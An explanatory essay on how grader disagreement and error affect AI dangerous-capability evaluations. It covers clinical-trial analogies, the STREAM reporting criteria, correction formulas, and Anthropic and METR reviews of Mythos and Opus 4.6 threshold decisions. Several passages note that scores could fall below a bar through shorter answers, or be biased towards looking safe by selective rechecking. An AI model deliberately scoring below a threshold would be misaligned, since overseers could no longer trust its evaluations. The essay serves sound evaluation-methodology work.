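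Frequent disagreement doesn't necessarily change a trial's result. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a stroke trial in which local and central assessors disagreed about how disabled 25.8% of patients were. The trial found no clear benefit from any of its three treatments with either set of scores. For one of the drugs, however, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.54 to 1.00 with the local scores and 0.62 to 1.14 with the central ones. An interval entirely below 1 would have been statistically significant, so the choice of assessors nearly changed whether that drug's result was significant.

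It did matter in PARAGON-HF, one of the seven heart-failure trials that Wandel and colleagues analysed. The result was borderline when based on the committee's decisions, but nominally positive when based on the local doctors' reports or on a second expert review that used less strict criteria. Wandel and several co-authors worked for Novartis, which sponsored all seven trials, so they had an interest in that conclusion.

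The committee in PARAGON-HF confirmed only 69% of the hospital admissions that local doctors attributed to heart failure. About 92% of the rejected cases lacked the documents needed to meet the criteria. Patients with a rejected admission later died at a rate of 9.3 per 100 patient-years, close to the 9.8 for patients with a confirmed admission and well above the 3.7 for patients with no reported admission. So some of the rejected cases were probably real, though Wandel and colleagues note that a hospital stay for any reason is a bad sign in these patients. An adjudicator who fails every weapons plan with a missing detail could make the same kind of mistake if the intended user could easily supply that detail.

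### Why blinding matters more in some tests than others

Clinical trials can tolerate a lot of misclassification because they compare two groups. If the assessors don't know who received which treatment, their mistakes affect both groups in much the same way. Kahan and colleagues express this as

$$\text{estimated difference} = \text{true difference} \times (1 - \varphi - \theta)$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of non-events that assessors wrongly count as events, and $\theta$ is the share of events that they miss. If both are 15%, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. That makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't create an effect where there is none.

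Without blinding, far fewer errors can change a trial's result, because the errors may favour one group. In Godolphin and colleagues' simulations using stroke trials, misclassifying between 1.9% and 6% of patients was enough to change the result when the errors favoured one group. When the errors were random, assessors in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients would have had to misclassify about 65% of the events.

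Other reviews also suggest that blinding matters most for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect of blinding assessors (a ratio of 1.01) when researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes. But for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios in trials with unblinded assessors were 0.64 times those in trials with blinded assessors, which made the treatments look better. The 0.64 comes from a single study, with a wide interval of 0.43 to 0.96. *The impact of blinding on trial results* draws on many more trials and concludes, with low certainty, that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits. Its evidence is somewhat stronger where researchers compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial.

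These findings apply most directly to uplift trials, which also compare two groups. If the graders don't know who used the AI, expensive adjudication may not change the estimated uplift much. If they do know, it is probably worth paying for blinded graders to score the plans again.

When one model is tested against a fixed threshold, there is no second group to compare it with, so grading errors do not cancel out. If 5% of a model's responses are dangerous, a single grader with the error rates in the earlier table would report 14%. Neither blinding nor a larger sample would correct that error. The medical evidence that adjudication rarely changes results is therefore not a good reason to skip adjudication when a model's score is near the threshold.

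Adjudicators in such a test still should not know the source of each response, how close the model's total is to the threshold, or which ruling would push it over. Otherwise, an adjudicator who already has a view about whether the company should release the model could decide the result by how they rule on a few borderline responses.

### What STREAM requires developers to disclose

To judge an adjudicated result, readers need to know how the testers reached it. Medical researchers often leave this out. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* notes that only about half of the trial reports that claimed to use both local and central assessment gave both sets of results.

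*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets 28 criteria for reports of chemical and biological benchmarks. A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for satisfying it partially and 0 otherwise. The table lists the six criteria about graders in tests that aren't multiple-choice.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Their number, how the testers recruited them, and any training |
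| Human grading process | The content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | The number of independent graders per item, and the procedure for settling disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a statement that none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |
| Autograder | The base model | Any fine-tuning or other modification |
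| Automated grading process | The rubric and instructions, and how the autograder judged answers | An example prompt, and how the testers combined repeated grades |
| Check on the autograder | Whether the testers compared it with human experts, another autograder or neither | A measure of agreement and the share of the test it covers, or the reason for not checking |

Under STREAM, developers can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, that vouches for them in the report. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully. To check whether different people would apply the criteria in the same way, five people scored two model reports using a late draft of STREAM, and its wording was then clarified.

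STREAM's criteria for human graders are also useful for red teaming and uplift trials, although its first version does not fully cover either. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had not published the rubric for its 2025 trial on acquiring biological weapons, so the trial would fall short of STREAM's minimum for the grading process. STREAM cites Anthropic's trial for its Claude 4 models as an example of a test that can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

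Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos 5.1 come closer on one point, because they describe how the three chemists' ratings differed. STREAM requires such a description when no agreement statistic is suitable, and three graders are too few for a meaningful one. For the crop-disease exercise, the most useful disclosure would be how well the graders agreed, since poor agreement would suggest that they could not have detected a gap in expertise between the teams.

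STREAM's criteria for grading don't require developers to publish the result before adjudication, or to show what another aggregation rule would have given. In the 100-item example, a developer could describe its graders, report their kappa, state that it excluded disputed items, and publish only the 39%. STREAM calls for developers to flag disagreements with important implications for the assessment, but developers decide which ones those are. If they also published how many items received each combination of original grades, and how each dispute ended, readers could calculate the 45%.

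## When disagreement between graders changes the conclusion

A single disputed grade can reverse a test's conclusion if the score is close to the threshold, but graders can disagree about dozens of responses without affecting it if the score is far away. Testers can measure this margin by counting how many grades would have to change for the result to cross the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 items and a threshold of 40 passes. A model with 42 passes would fall below the threshold if three of them became fails, but a model with 60 would do so only if 21 did. Medical researchers use a similar count, the fragility index, which is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change before a trial's result stopped being statistically significant.

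Testers can then compare this count with the number of disputes. If two graders each pass 42 items but disagree about 12, each has passed six that the other failed. The model gets 36 passes if every dispute ends in a fail and 48 if every dispute ends in a pass. The threshold lies between these totals, so the disputes could decide the result and the testers need to resolve them. If the graders each passed 60 items and disagreed about 12, the total would be between 54 and 66, and the model would reach the threshold however the disputes were resolved.

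The same approach works for an uplift trial. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Ten more people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the trial to show a significant benefit by a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Disputes about one or two borderline outcomes therefore could not have changed the finding of no significant benefit.

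Counting disagreements between graders doesn't reveal mistakes that all of them made. Testers also need to consider what kinds of errors their graders are likely to make and how those errors would affect the result.

### What makes a reversal more likely

Errors in one direction distort a score much more than random errors do. Suppose a grader makes 10 mistakes on a 100-item test. If each is as likely to be a wrong pass as a wrong fail, they mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about three points. If all 10 are wrong fails, the total drops by 10 points. A longer test reduces only the effect of random errors. With 100 mistakes on 1,000 items, random errors would typically move the score by about one percentage point, but one-sided errors would still move it by 10.

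A grader who is too harsh or too lenient shifts scores in one direction, and with few graders these errors have little chance to average out. Suppose severity varies between graders according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points out of 100, and a model's true score is 5 points above the cut-off. One randomly chosen grader would put the model below the cut-off 27% of the time, even after grading thousands of responses. The average of four graders would do so 11% of the time, and the average of 16 less than 1% of the time.

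Some aggregation rules also depend on only a few extreme grades. In the table below, 13 experts rated a model's help from 0 to 4, giving three 1s, seven 2s, two 3s and one 4.

| Rule for raising a concern | Result | Grades that must change to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Any expert gives a 4 | Concern | 1 |
| The mean is 2 or higher | Concern | 1 |
| The median is 2 or higher | Concern | 4 |
| At least a third of the experts give a 4 | No concern | 4 |

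The mean of 2.08 would fall below 2 if the expert who gave the 4 had given a 2. The median would fall below 2 only if at least four of the ten experts who gave a 2 or higher had graded below 2. The last rule requires a third of the 13 experts, rounded up to five, to give a 4, so four more would have to do so. A rule that one grade can trigger may still be right for a severe danger, but the testers then need to check that grade carefully.

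### How grading errors distort a success rate

When a model rarely succeeds, wrong passes can easily outnumber real successes. The size of the problem depends on the grader's sensitivity (the share of real successes it passes) and specificity (the share of real failures it fails).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 grades 1,000 responses, of which 20 are real successes, it would pass 18 of the successes and about 29 (3%) of the 980 failures. The reported success rate would be 4.7%, although the true rate is 2%, and about three in five of the passes would be wrong. If the threshold were 3%, the model would appear to have crossed it.

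In general, real successes contribute passes in proportion to the sensitivity, and real failures contribute them in proportion to 1 minus the specificity:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate and solving for it gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

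For the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 2%.

The same grader can make one model look more capable than it is and another less capable. With these error rates, the observed success rate is too high when the true rate is below about 23%, because the grader has many failures that it could pass by mistake. Above that, the observed rate is too low. A model that really succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 46.5% of the time. Testers therefore can't tell from the error rates alone whether a grader is strict or lenient, because that also depends on how often the model succeeds.

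The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the grader's specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same observed rate of 4.7% would imply a true rate of 3.1%, which is above the 3% threshold. A specificity of 0.96 would imply a true rate of 0.9%. Sensitivity matters much less when successes are rare. Any sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 gives a true rate between 1.8% and 2.3%.

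Testers could estimate the grader's specificity by giving it 200 responses that experts have identified as failures. But the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, which is far too wide to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Reducing the margin to half a point would require about 4,500 such responses.

### Errors in a trial with two groups

Grading errors that are equally common in both groups shrink an uplift, as Kahan and colleagues' formula showed. The measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of successes and failures graded correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, a true uplift of 20 percentage points is measured as 15. That could change the conclusion if a developer's threshold were 18 points, but equal errors can't create an uplift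 where none exists.

Grading errors that differ between the groups can create a false uplift. Suppose 30% of the plans in each group would work, and the grader passes 90% of those. The grader also wrongly passes 5% of the unworkable plans from people without AI and 15% of those from people with it. The observed success rates are then 30.5% and 37.5%, so the measured uplift is 7 points when the true uplift is zero.

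A difference in the grader's specificity between groups can also hide a real uplift. If AI raised the true success rate from 30% to 40%, but the grader had a specificity of 0.85 for the group without AI and 0.95 for the group with it, the observed rates would be 37.5% and 39%, an apparent uplift of 1.5 percentage points instead of 10.

Blinding prevents graders from favouring a group on purpose, but they can still make different errors on each group's plans because the plans themselves differ. A language model may help someone write a confident, well-organised plan in which a fatal mistake is hard to notice. Or graders may distrust polished writing and treat a sound step as a guess.

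Recruiting more participants would make a false result look more certain. Rates of 30.5% and 37.5% would not differ significantly with 100 people per group, but with 500 they would, at about the 2% level. To correct for differences in grading error between the groups, the testers need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group by having experts regrade a random sample of plans from both.

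### Correcting an autograder's results

An autograder can grade thousands of responses cheaply, so testers have good reason to keep its grades and correct them with a smaller number of expert ones. They can estimate the autograder's sensitivity and specificity on responses that experts have graded, then put these estimates into the formula for the true rate, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the observed rate, or the corrected rate will seem much more precise than it is.

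This approach assumes that the autograder makes errors at the same rate on the new responses as on those the experts graded. That assumption is doubtful if the expert-graded responses came from older, weaker models. If the autograder's specificity is lower on the new responses, the correction will remove too few wrong passes and overstate the new model's success rate.

A more recent method, prediction-powered inference, avoids this assumption by having experts regrade a random sample of the responses under test. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between the experts and the autograder on the sample to the autograder's overall result:

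$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{autograder's rate on all responses} + (\text{experts' rate} - \text{autograder's rate on the sample})$$

Suppose an autograder passes 4.7% of 2,000 responses, and experts regrade 200 of them. Of those 200, the autograder passed 10 (5%) and the experts pass four (2%). Subtracting the difference of 3 percentage points from 4.7% gives a corrected rate of 1.7%. Jin and colleagues found in *FUSE* that an autograder's errors can depend on the content of a response. The correction still works in that case because it estimates the average error on the same kinds of responses.

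The method doesn't always save work, though. If the autograder has the error rates in the earlier example, it makes more mistakes than there are real successes, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The 200 expert grades alone would give a standard error of 1.0, so the testers would do better to ignore the autograder. Newer versions give the autograder's grades less weight when they are unreliable, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.8.

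When successes are rare, testers can estimate the success rate much more precisely if experts regrade every pass and a random sample of the fails. In the same test of 2,000 responses, the autograder would pass about 95. If the experts confirmed 36 of these and found no successes among 400 randomly chosen fails, the testers could be 95% confident that the autograder had missed at most about 14 successes among all 1,905 fails. The true rate would then lie between about 1.8% and 2.5%, and the experts would have graded 495 responses. If they had instead graded 495 responses chosen at random from the whole test, the 95% interval around a rate of 2% would run from about 0.8% to 3.2%, which includes the 3% threshold.

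All these methods treat the experts' grades as correct. If the experts share a mistaken belief about which plans would work, the methods will reproduce that mistake.

### How often different ratings change a result

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often differences between graders changed the final result. It assessed how well developers had engineered 30 public AI agents, not whether the agents could do anything dangerous. Three autograders rated each agent from 0 to 3 on up to 40 features, such as whether its runs have a time or step limit, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. The rules included gates like those in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a low rating on certain features kept an agent at a low level regardless of its other ratings. Because Naik and colleagues did not run the agents, the rules capped every agent at level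 2.

When a second panel of autograders judged the same evidence, 13.8% of the ratings differed, but 27 of the 30 agents received the same level. In about half of the differences, one panel gave a rating and the other left the feature unrated. Many agents could easily have changed level. Nine of the 20 at level 1 had only one rating below the standard for the safety gate, so raising that rating would have got them through. Their levels mostly held because the graders usually agreed on the features that caused most of the failures. The graders agreed poorly about which agents fell short on two other gate features, but removing both from the gates would have changed only two levels.

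The results were much less stable when the graders saw different evidence. Each panel read a selection of files from the agent's code and documentation. For 22 of the agents, Naik and colleagues could compare panels whose files had been chosen using different versions of the selection procedure. About 25% of the ratings differed, and the panels gave the same level to only 11 of the 22 agents. Cohen's kappa for the levels was 0.09, which is little better than chance.

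Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings was still 0.81, which would normally indicate good agreement. But alpha left out features that only one of the panels had rated, and a missing rating could affect whether an agent passed a gate. Testers who report alpha should therefore also report how often graders declined to give a score and how often the panels reached the same final result.

The rating required at the safety gate affected the levels more than the scoring weights did, and more than the differences between panels that saw the same evidence. Lowering that rating from 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels. Randomly varying the weights, the credit for stronger evidence and a few other settings changed at most one level.

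These figures probably understate how often human graders would change a result, because the autograders all came from one model family and used the same prompt, and there were only three possible levels, the highest being level 2. Expert red teaming is also closer to the comparison with different evidence, since each expert holds a separate conversation with the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

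In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives the results of chemical and biological tests and, for most of them, a bar for "notable capability". The table lists five results and how large a change would reverse each one.

| Measure | Bar | Result | Change needed to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, signal of CB-2 | A third of experts, and at least three, give a 4 | No 4s | At least five grades |
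| Red teaming, signal of CB-1 | Median of 2 or higher | 2 | Possibly one grade |
| Virology protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 | About 30 of 52 recorded failures |
| Catastrophic scenario trial | One plan that is both highly uplifted and workable | None | One plan |
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The red-teaming result for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was the most secure. More than a dozen experts took part. None gave a 4, the grade for help comparable to a world-leading expert's, and only two of the biologists gave a 3. If every expert had been one point too strict, those two grades would have been 4s, one short of the minimum of three. Anthropic also consulted two chemists but did not report their grades. If both had given a 3, the same adjustment would have produced four 4s, still less than a third of the panel.

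Anthropic's rule could still miss a danger confined to chemistry. Even if both chemists had given the model a 4, the total would have been two 4s, too few to count as a signal of CB-2. The rule protects against one unusually generous expert, but it also requires agreement from biologists who may have learned nothing about the model's ability in chemistry.

Counting grades also doesn't reveal errors that affected all the experts. They tested an earlier version of the model, so if it was weaker than the final one, all their grades might have been too low. Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests and concluded that their relevant capabilities were similar. The grades could also have been too high. Several experts found that the model helped most with subjects they knew least about, and one warned that they might have been missing its mistakes there.

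The median of 2 exactly met the bar for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. If every expert had been one point too generous, the true median would have been 1. The number of individual grades that would have had to drop to bring the median below 2 depends on the full set, which the text of the card does not give. On a panel of 13, one would be enough if seven experts had given at least a 2, while five would be needed if eleven had. The uncertainty made little difference to Anthropic's decision, because the company applied the CB-1 safeguards even though it said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold.

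In the virology protocol trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 96 points and 18 gates, and failing any gate meant the whole procedure would fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

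An average of 4.3 failures across 12 protocols means about 52 in total. The total would have to fall to 21 to meet the bar, so graders would have had to be wrong about some 30 of the 52. By the misclassification formula, if the protocols really had 1.8 failures each and the graders found them all, they would also have had to fail about 15% of the correct steps to report 4.3. That is a high error rate for specialists with a detailed rubric, but it isn't impossible if they were very strict. The card reports no measure of agreement for this trial.

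Grader error could much more easily have reversed another of Anthropic's findings, that nobody had produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, so if a grader had been wrong about both, it would have passed every gate. That would matter more than the average to someone worried about a single capable attacker. It would therefore be worth having several graders recheck the two or three best protocols, even though rechecking all 12 would be very unlikely to change the average enough to reverse the conclusion based on it.

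In Anthropic's catastrophic scenario trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders judged even one plan both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. The graders found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans and considered the overall results consistent with earlier models. Without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether the best plan narrowly missed the bar or fell far short of it.

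The automated virology task had the closest result. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, on either side of the 0.80 bar. Anthropic developed the task with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and scored the answers against a rubric that gives credit for individual steps. It tested several versions of the model and reported the highest score on each automated test. Reporting the highest score makes sense when looking for the limit of a model's ability, but it tends to select scores that were high by chance. If three versions had scored 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81, the reported result would be above the bar and the average below it. The gap of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview had a capability that Opus 4.6 lacked.

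### The later Mythos models

Anthropic's results for the next two models confirm that small differences around 0.80 mean little. The table compares measures reported in at least two of the three system cards and includes the protocol trial.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task (bar 0.80) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task (bar 0.80) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
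| Virology Capabilities Test (bar 0.221) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 (updated test) |
| Biologists' uplift grades | Median 2, two 3s | Two at 3 or higher | Median 2 |
| Virology protocol trial (bar 1.8 failures) | 4.3 failures | Not listed | Not listed |

On the first task, Mythos 5 scored below both the bar and the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.82, and often left out small steps that earn points under the rubric. Anthropic did not regard the lower score as a real loss of capability, which is reasonable because Mythos 5 did as well or better on most of the other biological tests. But if that interpretation is right, a developer could bring a model below the bar just by training it to write more concisely.

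All the Mythos models scored more than twice the bar for the Virology Capabilities Test, so the small score shifts that followed Anthropic's update to the test could not change whether they cleared the bar.

Chemists who tested Mythos 5 rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. With Mythos 5.1, one of the three chemists gave a 0, while the other two rated it level with Mythos 5. If those two had both given a 4, the model would still have been one expert short of the minimum in Anthropic's April rule. But if one of them had also given a 0, the median would have fallen from 3 to 0.

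In the tabletop exercise on crop disease, a few teams could decide whether specialists or generalists did better. For Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalists, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

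Anthropic drew much the same conclusion both times, that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. Both results are also consistent with a moderate advantage for specialists. If the six teams in the Mythos 5 exercise had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic would need more teams to resolve this, since regrading the plans would not help much.

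Some of the rules also changed between models. For Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the DNA screening test indicated high concern if a model could evade every screening method for at least one pathogen. For Mythos 5.1, it indicated high concern only if the model met all five grading criteria for all 10 pathogens on every method. A single wrong pass could have triggered the earlier rule, but it would trigger the later one only if every other grade was also a pass. Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so the same grades could have led to different conclusions for the two models.

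Anthropic did not list the protocol trial, which had one of the clearest numerical thresholds, among the evaluations for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A blog commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that the CB-2 evaluations have drifted from formal tests towards general impressions because models keep passing the formal tests.

This makes it hard to check the result for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that no team's plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5, graders' estimates for a different task had ranged from 40 to 95 days, so this measure depends heavily on the task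 and on who makes the estimate.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. If the bar were a feasibility score of 8, graders would have to be wrong by at least five points on even the best plan. If it were 4, a single point on one plan could be enough.

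## Judging whether a capability threshold has been crossed

When test scores don't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, someone has to judge its overall ability. They may draw on expert opinion, staff experience and whatever tests are still informative. Outsiders can't check such a judgement by adding up the grades again, because no scoring rule connects the evidence to the answer. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is unusually well documented, because the company published the main figures and METR later examined some of the unpublished material.

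### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

A model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic considers doing the whole job much harder than doing most of the researcher's short tasks, because the job also requires competence over long projects.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. On a suite of small research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the suite's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the bar of 300 times that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It used an experimental scaffold that more than doubled its result under the standard one, so better scaffolds might reveal further abilities.

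Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic deliberately included other staff this time, but acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well.

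Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not chosen "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a replacement being feasible, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind when they answered, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

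The staff also found that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, keeping track of large codebases and revising its plans when it learned something new. These findings are arguably better evidence than the count, because they identify parts of the job that the model could not do.

After an internal team critiqued the evidence, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the case for this conclusion more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants in the same survey believed the model met the threshold, and used the survey to support the broader conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

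### METR's original and updated reviews

METR began its official review of that part of the risk report on 6 March 2026, with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. On 27 April it gave Anthropic two versions. The original review assesses the risk report as it stood that day. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

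The main difference between the versions concerns one of the five people Anthropic contacted, who never directly said that the chance of a replacement was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different", but still counted them among the 16 who did not believe that the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

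In its original review, METR rated the miscount a significant issue. It removed the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer. It also removed a minor criticism. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word, which made the result seem to rule out more than it did. METR recommends the original review because it assesses what Anthropic first published.

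The other criticisms appear in both versions. The most damaging is that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought a replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%.

METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the set of safeguards at stake, and its opening said the answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated the framing and the small sample as minor issues. It was more concerned about whether staff could estimate such things accurately, given what it had learned from its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers. It especially doubted that people could judge the most a model they had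 barely used might do with better tools.

Even if the survey answers had been accurate, Anthropic's argument would have been incomplete. A model could create much of the danger without fully replacing a researcher. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could accelerate dramatically while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. If another dangerous field were easier to automate, a survey of AI researchers could miss the danger there.

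METR recommends that future surveys use neutral wording and include more respondents and a description of how long each had used the model. It also suggests adding an answer such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

### What the 16 answers can support

The table below gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of all technical staff who would have said that a replacement was likely or already possible. The intervals use the exact binomial method and treat the 16 people as a random sample. Anthropic chose them deliberately, so the real uncertainty is greater.

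| Way of counting | Share answering yes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16, as Anthropic reported | 0% | 0% to 21% |
| 0 of 15, leaving out the missing answer | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| 1 of 16, counting the missing answer as yes | 6% | 0.2% to 30% |
| 5 of 16, the first answers | 31% | 11% to 59% |

Even if Anthropic's count were correct, about a fifth of its technical staff could still have believed a replacement was likely. Leaving out the missing answer hardly changes the interval, but counting it as a yes raises the upper end to 30%.

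These percentages measure how many people hold an opinion, not how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose all 16 people in one group think there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher. They all answer "unlikely", so the result is 0 of 16. In another group, five people put the chance at 60% and eleven put it at 2%, so the result is 5 of 16. The second group's count looks more worrying, but its average estimate is only about 20%, half that of the first.

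Surveying more people would not fix this. If 1,600 people all answered "unlikely", the interval for the share answering yes would shrink to between 0% and about 0.2%, but every one of them might still put the chance at 40%. Colleagues who use the same model with the same tools can also make the same mistake. If none of them has tried a much better scaffold, they may all underestimate what the model could do with one. The result on the code task suggests this was a real possibility for Opus 4.6.

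Anthropic asked people about their own areas of research, so the share of yes answers could instead indicate how much of the company's work the model could take over. Each yes would then mean that the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that person's area. Anthropic had no fixed cut-off, but it expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive many yes answers across most or all areas. Five yes answers out of 16 probably fall short of that. Anthropic could have published the first answers as its main result and still argued that the model had not crossed the threshold, without having to defend the follow-up.

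### Why rechecking only alarming answers biases the result

METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five people hard. However, rechecking only the alarming answers biases the result even if nobody feels pressured and every correction is right.

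Suppose 100 employees take a survey, and 20 of them would answer "likely" if they understood the question. On the first attempt, 15% of people misread it and give the opposite answer. Of the 20, 17 answer "likely", and so do 12 of the other 80, which makes 29. If the company contacts only those 29, the 12 who misread the question correct themselves and the total falls to 17, but the three who wrongly answered "unlikely" are not asked again.

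The correct figure is 20, so 17 is closer than 29 and the follow-up was worth doing. But all of the remaining error makes the model look safer than it is. If the company had contacted only the people who answered "unlikely", the total would have risen to 32. It would have reached 20 only by contacting everyone. The same problem arises when a senior grader reviews only the responses that a first grader passed.

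In Anthropic's survey, nobody followed up with the 11 people who answered "unlikely". Some of them might also have misunderstood the threshold, for example by imagining a senior researcher. Several respondents said the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some help. If any of these respondents answered "unlikely", that answer deserved a follow-up as much as a "likely" from someone who saw little benefit from the model.

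Anthropic could have avoided the bias by sending all 16 people the same clarified question in writing, which would have meant contacting only 11 more. Someone with no part in the decision could have collected the replies. Anthropic could also have published the first and second answers side by side, with any missing replies counted separately, so that readers could see how much the clarification mattered.

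### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR's own software tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic also gave METR some non-public evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. This evidence made the risk seem lower but was not enough by itself. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

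METR's software tests fit well with what the staff reported. Transformer placed Opus 4.6 roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard time horizon of 11.3 hours, which is far short of managing a project for weeks. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated its own research might not announce it.

The public record also came too late to help with the release decision. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the harm would have occurred during those months of use. METR's review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model much more than it supports how Anthropic reached it in February. By August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

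### What outside reviewers need to see

MCNAIR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a similar verdict on CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. From the public evidence, MCNAIR agreed that the model probably did not cross it, but criticised Anthropic for relying so heavily on a small number of experts. By MCNAIR's reading, the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemistry.

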